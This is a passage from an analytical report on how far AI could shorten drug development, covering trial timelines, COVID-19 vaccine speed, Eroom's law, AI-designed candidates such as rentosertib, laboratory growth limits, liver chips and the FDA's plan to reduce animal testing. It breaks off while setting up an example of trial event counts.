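The two fastest drugs in Brown's sample saved time in different ways. Osimertinib, for lung cancer, took 984 days from its first trial on 6 March 2013. It received accelerated approval, in which the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint such as tumour shrinkage and the company confirms the benefit afterwards. Elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without accelerated approval. Its maker, Vertex, had already brought three drugs for the disease to market, each after more than 2,000 days in development, so by the fourth it knew the biology, the patients and what the FDA wanted.

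Sotorasib, a more recent lung cancer drug, took about 2.8 years. Amgen extended its phase 1 trial directly into phase 2, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in May 2021 because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients. The drug acts on a particular mutant form of the protein KRAS, so Amgen enrolled only patients whose tumours carried that mutation. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports that cancer drugs matched to patients in this way spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs.

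Smith and colleagues also attribute fast development to a focus on rare diseases, because seven of the eight fast drugs they profile had orphan status, which the FDA gives to drugs for rare conditions. But Brown and colleagues found that orphan drugs took 1.5 years longer to develop than other drugs, after accounting for accelerated approval and other factors. Brown's comparison is the better guide to development time for a typical rare-disease programme, because Smith's team looked only at fast cases and so left out orphan drugs that spent years searching for patients.

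The COVID-19 vaccines took much less time to develop than any of these. Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of a vaccine made from mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The German company BioNTech developed another mRNA vaccine with Pfizer.

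| Step, all in 2020 | Moderna | Pfizer–BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 23 April |
| Large efficacy trial begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| First efficacy result | 16 November | 9 November |
| Application to the FDA | 30 November | 20 November |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December | 11 December |

Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine even earlier, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. Drugs and vaccines for infections had historically taken about eight years from first human trial to approval, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies*. (An emergency authorisation needs less evidence than full approval, which the FDA gave to the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in August 2021 and to Moderna's in January 2022.)

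Moderna and the NIH spent two days on the final design of their Covid-19 vaccine and eleven months on nearly everything else, so a faster design process could have saved them two days at most. But the design was quick only because of earlier research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Later, researchers studying the related virus MERS found how to hold the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. AI might well shorten that kind of research.

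High infection rates made the COVID-19 vaccine trials quick. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and planned to do their final analysis once 164 of them had caught the disease. By mid-November 2020 they had 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been ten times rarer, the companies would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long.

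The developers also overlapped steps that usually follow one another. Moderna began phase 3 while phase 2 was still running, and the FDA examined data as they arrived. Governments took on much of the financial risk. The United States gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Germany gave BioNTech up to €375 million. With that support, the companies could produce doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

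The Covid-19 vaccine trials, as designed, could not have finished in the two months Amodei suggests. Participants had their two doses three or four weeks apart, and the FDA asked for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second. Those waits alone come to almost three months, without phase 1 or recruitment. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have produced an efficacy result sooner, but regulators would still have had to accept a shorter safety follow-up to meet the two-month timeline.

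Some of these conditions carry over to chronic disease. A government could pay for overlapping trials of an Alzheimer's drug, and a regulator could read the data as they come in. But with a 28% success rate in phase 2, a company that always started phase 3 early would pay for about 2.6 phase 3 trials of drugs that fail phase 2 for every trial of a drug that passes, and would expose thousands of patients to drugs that don't help them. The infection rate does not carry over, because heart attacks and dementia don't come in waves and public money can't make them appear sooner in a placebo group. Prior knowledge helps only with diseases that researchers already understand well enough, as they did cystic fibrosis.

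### Eroom's law

The cost of new medicines has risen for decades while the tools for finding them have improved. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady growth of computing power. Scannell co-wrote a 2020 paper that found an upturn after 2010, but *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a 2026 essay by a biotechnology investor in The Century of Biology, cites later work by Scannell in which the decline continues.

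Scannell and colleagues proposed several causes. New drugs have to beat effective older ones, many of which are now cheap. If a standard statin already prevents many heart attacks, a new drug needs a very large trial to show a small additional benefit. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies spent too freely when money was plentiful. The industry also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, which is fast but may predict effects in patients poorly. Chancellor favours a related explanation, that researchers found drugs for the easiest targets first.

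Most of the decline must come from higher spending on each candidate, because failure rates haven't risen enough to explain it. By Filipova's averages, about 10% of candidates succeeded in the 1960s and about 9% in the 2010s. The success rate halved between the 1980s and the 2010s, but Eroom's law implies a tenfold fall in new drugs per research dollar over those thirty years.

The Century of Biology, following Teslo, attributes most of this to clinical trials. It cites a 2024 report for the US government in which non-clinical research accounted for 7% of a drug's direct cost and the three phases of clinical trials for about 68%. Studies after approval were an additional cost, more than three times that of the non-clinical research. It also quotes George Yancopoulos, a founder of Regeneron, who said that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost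 $500,000. Inflation accounts for only a small part of that increase.

If AI made all non-clinical research free, companies would save only 7% of the direct cost. But better early research could also reduce clinical costs, because a badly chosen target can lead to an expensive failure in phase 3. The Century of Biology notes that drugs with support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed. If AI improved success rates by that much, it would save far more than it would by making laboratory work cheaper. There is little evidence so far that it can. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed phase 1, but for most drugs that phase doesn't properly test whether they work.

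## Medicines designed with AI that have reached human trials

By 25 November 2026, neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved an AI-discovered drug, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a website that tracks such approvals. According to the site, 117 "AI-enabled" candidates from 63 companies had entered human trials by July 2025. 凤凰网 reports that the FDA has received more than 500 drug submissions involving AI since 2016.

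These figures differ because they count different things. In many of the FDA's 500 submissions, companies used AI to choose a dose, analyse trial data or check manufacturing quality, and AI may have played no part in creating the drug itself. An "AI-enabled" candidate can be a new molecule for a known target, or an old drug that a program matched to a new disease. The website uses a stricter definition of AI discovery, which requires AI to have picked both the target and the molecule, and only one drug that meets it has reached phase 3.

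### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine is developing rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years. Two approved drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but do not restore it.

Insilico first used a program called PandaOmics to search molecular data from scarred tissue, along with papers, patents and trial results. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that the model learned to predict promising targets from data that stopped at a fixed date. Its top candidate among kinases, a class of enzymes, was TNIK, which helps pass on the signals that drive scarring. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but nobody had tested a drug against it for fibrosis in people. A second program then generated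 molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme, and chemists made and tested some of them.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a preclinical candidate, a molecule ready for formal safety testing. Phase 1 began in February 2022, roughly 30 months after the project started. The main phase 1 trial enrolled 78 healthy volunteers and found no serious safety problem.

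The next trial was a phase 2a, a small early version of phase 2, at 22 Chinese hospitals. According to *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the results that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, the hospitals enrolled 71 patients within nine months, starting in June 2023. Patients took a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. The most encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo.

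With so few patients, both averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. The difference between the groups is about 119 mL, and a rough calculation puts its interval at −10 to 250 mL, which includes no effect. This was also the best result among three schedules, and choosing the best of several tends to exaggerate the benefit. Sixteen of the 71 patients withdrew, according to 凤凰网. In two other patients, lung readings taken before treatment differed by more than 600 mL, five times the apparent benefit.

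Insilico nevertheless went straight to phase 3 in China. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped phase 2b, the larger trial that companies often use to confirm a benefit and settle the dose. This saved time by accepting more risk, not by using AI. Pamrevlumab, another IPF drug, had slowed the decline in lung function in a 48-week phase 2 trial of 103 patients but failed in phase 3 in 2023.

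On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The trial is expected to enrol 320 people and treat each for 52 weeks. According to GeneOnline, it will use 47 centres in China, and its main endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. In the trials that led to nintedanib's approval, patients on placebo lost a little over 200 mL in a year. At that rate, they would have lost about 50 mL in 12 weeks, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error.

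The dates show where rentosertib gained time:

| Stage | Rentosertib | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Project start to preclinical candidate | 18 months | 54 months in the Eli Lilly model; 30–48 months by Insilico's estimate |
| Preclinical candidate to phase 1 | about 12 months | 12 months in the Eli Lilly model |
| Start of phase 1 to start of phase 3 | 55 months | 71 months on BIO's averages |
| Treatment of each phase 3 patient | 12 months | 12 months for nintedanib and pirfenidone |

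AI accounts for much of the saving in the first row, which is three years against the Eli Lilly model, or one to two and a half years against the range Insilico Medicine (2026) gives for traditional discovery. The 16 months saved between phase 1 and phase 3 are about what a company might expect to save by leaving out a trial. Even so, 25 months passed between the last patient's final visit in phase 2a and the first dose in phase 3, which is longer than the 18 months Insilico needed to find the target and design the drug.

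Phase 3 will probably take most of the rest of the decade. If the 47 centres each recruit about one patient every three months, as the earlier 22 did, they will need 19 months to find 320 people. The last patient would then finish in spring 2029. If the application takes six months to prepare and ten to review, approval would come in about August 2030. That would be eight and a half years after phase 1 began, close to the median in Brown's sample. Quicker recruitment or a faster review could bring approval forward to 2029, but rentosertib would still have spent roughly as long in human testing as a drug found by older methods.

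The pace of testing depends partly on where a company runs its trials. GEN reported in 2023 that the FDA had cleared a parallel phase 2a trial in the United States, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives the trial's enrollment target as 60 patients. That trial was still enrolling when the Chinese results came out in 2025.

### Zasocitinib, Isomorphic Labs and the melanoma vaccine

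Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the next candidate to become the first approved AI drug, though it has a weaker claim to that description than rentosertib. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* reports that it beat an approved rival in phase 3 and that the FDA aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, started around 2016 with software that calculates from physics how tightly a molecule should bind. Computation helped design a better molecule, but its target, an enzyme called TYK2, was already known, and biologists had good reason to trust it. The FDA approved another drug against TYK2 in 2022. Even with a known target, going from design to an FDA decision on zasocitinib will have taken about eleven years, and the drug controls psoriasis but does not cure it.

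Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to the same website, while Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, puts its fundraising for the year at $5 billion. In early 2025 Hassabis hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year. The company later moved its target for the first human dose to the end of 2026, but it had not dosed anyone by 25 November. If a first trial begins in early 2027 and the drug takes the median time in Brown's sample, approval would come in 2035. At the pace of osimertinib, the fastest drug in that sample, it would come in late 2029.

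The most important clinical success involving AI so far is probably a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck. Doctors sequence a patient's tumour and healthy tissue, and algorithms rank the mutations by how likely they are to provoke an immune attack. Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine for that patient, encoding up to 34 of the mutated fragments. In August 2026 the companies announced results from a phase 3 trial of 1,137 people who had undergone surgery to completely remove high-risk melanoma. Adding the vaccine to the immunotherapy drug Keytruda reduced recurrence and spread to distant organs, 凤凰网 reports. The companies have not yet published the hazard ratios, which compare the rate of these events in the two groups, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Researchers are still following patients to find out whether they live longer.

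Machine learning is essential to the vaccine's design because it chooses which of the many mutations in each patient's tumour to target. But the trial had no group whose vaccine targeted mutations chosen another way, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the algorithm. The vaccine is also a poor example of recent AI speeding up medicine. Human testing began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the phase 3 trial started in 2023. Transformer calls it "a huge stretch" to cite the vaccine as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines.

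### Whether AI-derived candidates fail less often

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues, several of them at the Boston Consulting Group, published the best-known estimate of how often AI-derived drugs succeed in clinical trials. Among the drugs they could assess, 21 of 24 had passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. Pearlman reads this as evidence that AI has made molecules more drug-like without yet making them more likely to work.

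The samples are too small to support much more than that. Ten phase 2 results are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%, which includes both Chancellor's 28% for the whole industry and a rate more than twice as high. The phase 1 rate is more informative because its range, 68% to 97%, lies well above Chancellor's 47%.

Part of that phase 1 advantage may come from how companies choose and test their candidates. The sample included existing drugs being tested for new uses, some of which had already proved tolerable in people. Large companies also tend to drop weak drugs in phase 1, which lowers the industry's pass rate, while a small company whose investors are waiting for progress has a reason to continue. IQVIA's newer figure of 75% also comes from small companies and has the same weakness.

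Dropping drugs for lack of money also affects the success rates. Fortune (2025) reports that Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, shelved three drugs to cut costs after a merger, though the company called the decision "data-driven". Adding three such drugs to the phase 2 failures would lower the success rate from 4 out of 10 (40%) to 4 out of 13 (31%).

Later results have been mixed. An AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). In August 2026, a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* led by the chemist Andreas Bender called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited" (reported in Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). The team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate across development,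 and found that a higher success rate around phase 2 would help most, as co-author David Shaywitz explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Yet much of the AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because that area has plenty of good data.

### More candidates for the same trials

Candidate medicines are becoming easier to design. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude ran specialised protein-design programs for a day or two at a time. An outside laboratory made 1,320 of the designs, and 354 bound to their intended targets. None is a medicine yet, but a few years ago this much design work would have occupied a team of specialists.

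Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI drug design, argued on his blog LifeSciVC in October 2026 that such abundance will make the industry less productive for the next three to five years. As Pearlman explains Booth's reasoning, AI lets small teams do work that once took a large research department, but the models learn from known biology and predict poorly outside it. Booth therefore expects companies to aim most of their new candidates at the same proven targets, and he counts more than 100 programmes against each of the eight most popular targets. These candidates will compete for safety laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many will reach the market but lose to an existing drug. He grants that patients may still gain, since the best of a hundred similar drugs could be very good, but he expects lower returns for investors.

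Clinical development is already crowded. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, liangchang counts more than 300 clinical programmes against CD19, the protein that the first CAR-T therapies target. a16z's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed near 50 a year. That comparison is weaker evidence of crowding than it looks, because a candidate that entered trials in 2022 would not normally win approval until about 2030.

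Amodei expects AI to produce more drug candidates, and better ones. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Transformer quotes, he predicts many treatments that "work really well out of the blue". If he is right, companies would run fewer trials of drugs that fail. The investor behind The Century of Biology also expects more and better medicines from AI.

Suppose hospitals can run 100 phase 2 trials a year. At Chancellor's success rates, 28 of those drugs would go on to phase 3 and 14 would win approval. Having ten times as many candidates to choose from would not change these numbers unless companies also got better at picking the ones that will work in people. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate, the same 100 trials would lead to 28 approvals, but hospitals would have to run 56 phase 3 trials instead of 28.

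A rising phase 2 success rate would not on its own show that AI is transforming medicine, because companies can also raise the rate by choosing safer targets. A hundred more drugs like zasocitinib might succeed unusually often and still leave most incurable diseases without a cure. Rentosertib is a test of the more ambitious claim that AI can find a new target that matters in patients, and its phase 3 trial is unlikely to produce results before 2028.

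## Experiments in cells, organoids and animals

Software that proposes molecules faster does not make the cells and animals used to test them grow faster. McCarty notes that a human cell in a dish divides about once a day. Researchers who edit a gene in one cell and need a million copies therefore have to wait about 20 days, the time it takes for 20 doublings.

| Process | Typical time |
|---|---|
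| A human cell divides in a dish | about 1 day |
| Human stem cells turn into beating heart cells | 1–2 weeks |
| Human stem cells turn into insulin-producing cells | 4–5 weeks |
| Lab-grown human brain tissue reaches a stage like that around birth | 250–300 days |
| A mouse goes from conception to breeding age | 9–11 weeks |
| A transplanted line of cancer cells forms a tumour in a mouse | 2–4 weeks |
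| A patient's own tumour becomes a usable mouse model | 4–8 months |
| Chronic toxicity study | 6 months in rodents, 9 months in another species |
| Rodent cancer study | 2 years |

Douglas Melton's group at Harvard described the insulin-producing cells in 2014, and Manuel Hidalgo and colleagues gave the range for patients' tumours the same year. The last two rows follow International Council for Harmonisation guidelines, which the FDA and most other large regulators apply. Companies normally need the chronic studies before running a trial longer than six months, and they need the cancer studies for drugs that people will take continuously for six months or more. The brain-tissue figure comes from a study described below, and the remaining figures are standard laboratory values.

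These waits often follow one another. Suppose a researcher has two strains of mice, each with a different mutation, and wants mice that inherit both mutations from both parents. If the researcher crosses the strains and then crosses their offspring with each other, about 1 in 16 of the grandchildren will have the right combination. This takes roughly five months, including the time the grandchildren need to grow up, and the disease may take months more to appear.

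### What robots can shorten

Laboratory projects also include a lot of time when nothing is growing, while people move liquids, photograph cells, order supplies or are away for the weekend. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays, and most of that time was clearly not taken up by biological processes. Its developers thought that better planning could cut the project to two months, and that running without interruption could cut it to one or two weeks.

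Automation would speed up other projects much less. One of the eight researchers Hebenstreit's team consulted needed to measure an effect three months after a treatment. A robot could have taken the samples, but it would still have had to wait three months.

Animal work is also harder to automate than work with cells. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology because it requires many small decisions based on faint signals. Transformer predicts that robots won't be able to handle wriggling mouse pups for years, perhaps decades. That may be too pessimistic given how fast robotics is advancing, but automation would not shorten mouse gestation, which takes three weeks.

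### Human tissue that develops at a human pace

Brain tissue is the slowest item in the table that involves only cells. In a 2021 study, Aaron Gordon and colleagues tracked gene activity for almost two years in human brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells to imitate part of the brain. The organoids took 250 to 300 days, about as long as a pregnancy, to reach a stage resembling the brain around birth.

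Cells keep their species' pace of development even in a dish, with no womb or body, apparently in part because the timing is built into them. In 2020 Teresa Rayon and colleagues at the Francis Crick Institute in London turned mouse and human stem cells into the same type of nerve cell using the same sequence of steps. The mouse cells finished more than twice as fast. The team ruled out differences in the signals the cells received and in the DNA sequence of the genes involved as the cause. But proteins lasted about twice as long in the human cells, and the cells took about twice as long to divide. If each step has to wait for the previous step's proteins to clear, longer-lasting proteins would slow the whole sequence.

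Later experiments showed that researchers can change this pace:

- Ryohei Iwata and colleagues in Belgium reported in 2023 that human neurons have less active mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, than mouse neurons of the same age. When the team stimulated the mitochondria, the human neurons matured weeks ahead of time.
- Lorenz Studer's group in New York found in 2024 that chemical marks on the packaging of DNA hold maturation back. Briefly blocking the enzymes responsible, before the neurons formed, made them mature faster.
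- The same group published a mixture of four chemicals that sped up every sign of maturity it measured in neurons, including electrical activity and the number of connections.
- In 2013 Thomas Südhof's group at Stanford skipped most of development. It switched on a single gene in human stem cells and had working neurons in under two weeks.

Each shortcut has drawbacks. Südhof's method produces mainly one type of neuron, without the tissue's structure or its supporting cells, so the team had to add supporting cells from mice. It also skips the intermediate stages, which researchers may need in order to study how autism or epilepsy begins in the womb. The four-chemical mixture alters DNA packaging and calcium signalling, which makes diseases that involve either one harder to study.

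Even a fully grown organoid is far too young to model diseases of old age. In 2013 Studer's group tried to age neurons artificially with progerin, the protein that causes progeria, a rare disease of premature aging. Neurons from Parkinson's patients then showed damage not normally seen in young cells. It is doubtful that progerin reproduces ordinary aging, since most people with Parkinson's don't have progeria.

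The nine months are not biologically fixed, and an AI that better understood the cell's timing might shorten them considerably. But showing that a fast-grown neuron behaves like a slow-grown one requires growing the slow one at least once.

### How well animal results carry over to people

Time in the laboratory is useful only if the results predict what happens in patients. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) brings together 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had won approval. Treatments that reached each stage took a median of 5 years from the first animal study to a human study, 7 to a randomised trial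 and 10 to approval.

The same paper reports 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people. For each of 62 treatments, Ineichen and colleagues compared the share of animal studies with a positive result to the share of human studies with a positive result, and then averaged the ratios. The 86% is therefore compatible with 5% approval, because it does not measure how many of the drugs that work in mice also work in humans. Such an average can be high even when the individual predictions are poor. Suppose drug A succeeds in 9 of 10 animal studies and 5 of 10 human studies, while drug B succeeds in 5 of 10 animal studies and 9 of 10 human studies. The ratios of human to animal success are 5/9 and 9/5, which average to 1 on the logarithmic scale that such analyses use. That would count as perfect agreement, although the drug that did better in animals did worse in humans.

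The 62 treatments were also a select group, since each had at least five animal studies and had been tested in people. Their share of positive results fell as the tests became stricter, from 79% of animal studies to 62% of all human studies and 50% of randomised trials. A "positive" study could be small and have no control group, and Ineichen's team relied on the conclusions each study reported. Weak animal studies and weak early trials can give matching results because both exaggerate the benefit. Ineichen's team considers this a more likely explanation for the low approval rate than useful treatments failing strict trials or being rejected by regulators.

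The reviews behind these figures give examples of differences between animal studies and patients. Researchers often tested stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, whereas most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, and patients after about 19.4 minutes. One cancer-killing virus shrank 80% to 100% of tumours in animals but at most 24% in people. Better-designed animal experiments could fix the first two problems.

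The 5% figure is also less general than it looks. Of the 281 treatments behind it, 166 were for diseases of the circulation, including stroke and cardiac arrest, and only about 1% of those won approval. Leaving them out would raise the rate to roughly 10%. Many of the treatments, such as melatonin for stroke, were never a drug company's main project. If half of all treatments are tested in people and 5% win approval, about one in ten of those tested in people succeeds, close to the usual rate for drugs entering trials.

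Other reviews with smaller or narrower samples reach similar conclusions. *Animal to human translation*, a scoping review from 2019, describes a direct comparison of six treatments in which animal and human results agreed for three. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covers 1,257 studies of sudden injuries in small rodents, 20% of which led to human trials. It classifies only 3 of 83 drugs as clear successes for the use tested in the animals, though regulators had approved another 29 for other uses. *The 5% Problem*, which follows how other scientists have cited Ineichen's paper, reports that some of them defend animal models as indispensable in particular fields and others consider the models exhausted.

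### Testing drugs on a liver chip

The main alternative for safety testing is the organ-on-a-chip, a small device in which fluid flows through channels past living human cells. In the liver chip made by the company Emulate, a porous membrane separates liver cells from three other cell types found in the liver.

Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs on 870 Liver-Chips. The staff who dosed the chips and analysed the results didn't know which drug was which. The drugs included seven pairs, each made up of one that had injured patients' livers and a chemically similar one that had caused much less injury or none. One of the harmful drugs, fialuridine, had looked acceptable in animals, but in a 1993 hepatitis B trial it caused severe liver damage in 7 of 15 patients, and 5 died.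 Patients fell ill only after two or three months of treatment. The chip detected fialuridine's toxicity within eight days of dosing, and its cells tolerated the harmless drug paired with it.

To classify a drug, Ewart and colleagues compared the lowest concentration that harmed the cells on the chip with the highest concentration in patients' blood. With a cut-off that earlier researchers had used for clusters of liver cells, the chip detected 12 of the 15 harmful drugs tested on cells from two donors. The team then corrected for the part of each drug that binds to proteins and chose a new cut-off. This raised the chip's sensitivity, the share of harmful drugs it detects, to 13 of 15, or 87%. Cell clusters detected 47% after a similar correction. The chip's specificity, the share of harmless drugs it correctly identifies as harmless, was 100%.

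The 100% specificity comes from correct results on only three harmless drugs, which is compatible with a true specificity as low as about 30%. The 87% is probably a little high, because the team chose the cut-off that worked best on the drugs being tested. Most of the authors worked for Emulate.

The choice of drugs matters more for whether the chip could replace animal tests. Every harmful drug in the set had already passed animal testing, so the study shows that the chip can detect some harms that animal tests miss. It cannot show whether the chip would detect the harms that animal tests find, because drugs that fail in animals rarely reach people, and their effects on the human liver are usually unknown. The results therefore support using the chip alongside animal tests much more strongly than using it instead of them.

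In a larger test, Shinozawa and colleagues screened 238 marketed drugs in liver organoids, with a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 88.9%, as cited in the 2026 review *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances*. The larger number of drugs makes these figures more believable than the chip's perfect specificity. Newer models are becoming cheaper and quicker. The one described in *In Vitro Three-Dimensional Human Liver Model* (2026) produces results in 10 days, but its developers have tested it on only ten compounds.

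A liver chip also leaves out most of what can go wrong in a body. The allergy drug terfenadine, for example, can disturb the heart's rhythm, but the liver normally turns almost all of it into a harmless substance first. Patients were in danger when another medicine blocked that conversion. A heart chip would show that terfenadine is dangerous, and a liver chip would show that the body clears it, but neither would show when a patient is at risk. Ewart and colleagues left out one recommended drug, pemoline, because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that their chip could not reproduce. Eight days of dosing is also a poor test of a pill that people take for thirty years. Wangikar, Cherradi and colleagues (2026), in *A new in vitro rat liver platform capturing biological diversity*, write that no validated alternative can yet assess whole-body toxicity on its own. Researchers are trying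 to fill this gap with chips that link several organs and with computer models of cells.

### The FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests before human trials in December 2022. In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which starts with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise its targets. The FDA aims to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in safety testing within three to five years.

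Antibodies are a sensible place to begin because they often bind to human proteins that animals lack or have in a different form. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received the antibody TGN1412, which had seemed safe in monkeys at up to 500 times the human dose. All six suffered a severe immune reaction and organ failure. Scientists have since developed tests on human blood and immune cells to detect this danger. These tests need validation too. In a 2015 paper that the FDA cites, the whole-blood versions predicted the TGN1412 reaction poorly.

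The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes the first year of that effort. The most concrete change is a draft guidance from December 2025 that allows companies developing antibodies for diseases other than cancer to replace the usual six-month monkey study with a three-month one, plus an assessment of all the other evidence on risk. In some cases they can skip monkeys altogether. The agency is also reviewing more than 16 proposed new methods, and one liver chip has reached the final stages. But the FDA acknowledges that validated alternatives do not yet exist for testing harm to a developing fetus or chronic toxicity, and the long waits come from chronic toxicity studies.

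In September 2026 the agency replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout its regulations. FDA (2026) explains that the rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. Another bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, would require the agency to carry out the 2022 law in full. The House passed its version in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter’s bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026). The Senate had passed a different version in December 2025. *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, from the campaign group Species Unite, notes that both chambers still have to agree on one text.

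RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that outside experts see early results but expect difficulty extending the plan and getting other countries to follow. A company that wants to sell worldwide has to satisfy the strictest regulator. Alex Rubinsteyn, who works on personalised cancer vaccines at the University of North Carolina, supports less animal testing but says in The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?* that the change could be a disaster or allow much faster progress.

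### How many months this could save

For an antibody, the new guidance shortens one study by three months. The FDA says developing an antibody takes up to nine years, so the reduction is less than 3%. It may save no time overall, because companies can run the longer animal studies during early human trials.

Replacing all animal studies before the first human dose would save somewhat more. Finding the right doses, treating two species for a month, examining the tissues and writing the report together take perhaps six months. Repeated runs on several types of chip might take two months, saving four if the company has the drug ready for human use by then. Animal experiments also slow the earlier design work. A project that needs three consecutive three-month mouse experiments would save another six months if a month-long test on human tissue could replace each one.

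That makes about ten months in total. These durations are assumptions, and a project on a slow-growing tumour would gain more. But ten months is about 6% of a typical programme, which takes almost 14 years if one adds Eli Lilly's 5.5 years of discovery and preclinical work to Brown's median of 8.3 years in human testing.

The two-year rodent cancer study adds no time to this estimate because companies usually run it alongside the human trials. If AI shortened those trials drastically, the study would become an obstacle. A medicine that went from idea to approval in one year, as Amodei thinks possible, would reach patients before the study finished. Regulators could accept the result after approval, as they already do for some serious diseases, or waive the study. The FDA now lets companies argue from existing evidence that a cancer study would add no useful information. Either change would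 expose patients to some of the cancer risk that the study can now detect before approval.

Better prediction could save far more time than faster testing. By BIO's averages, a drug that fails at the end of phase 2 has spent almost six years in human trials. A human-tissue test that reliably identified such drugs before trials began would save several times the ten months, even if it took as long as the mouse experiment it replaced. The liver chip can't predict most failures because it tests only for liver injury. Ewart and colleagues estimate that liver injury causes 13% of safety-related trial failures, and many more drugs fail because they do not work.

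## How the course of a disease sets the length of a trial

Even if a laboratory test could identify effective drugs, researchers would still have to show the benefit in patients. How long that takes depends largely on how often, and how soon, the disease causes the harm that the drug is meant to prevent. For outcomes such as heart attacks, fractures and deaths, researchers often run an event-driven trial, in which they analyse the results once a preset number of events has occurred across both groups. As *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains, such a trial reaches its planned statistical power however quickly patients enrol. However, researchers don't know at the start when the trial will end.

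### How many events a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, researchers usually use a formula from the statistician David Schoenfeld:

Events needed = 4 × (zα + zβ)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the treated group's event rate divided by the control group's, and ln is the natural logarithm. zα sets the false-positive rate and is 1.96 for a two-sided rate of 5%. zβ sets the power, the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, and is 1.28 for 90% power.

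Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives the formula from the precision of the estimate. After e events, the estimate of ln HR has a standard error of about 2/√e. Researchers need enough events for the true effect to be zα + zβ times that error, or 3.24 times with these values. The number of participants and the length of follow-up do not appear in the formula and determine only how quickly the events occur.

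Suppose 10,000 people join a trial on the same day, half of them take the drug, and 1% of the control group has an event each year.

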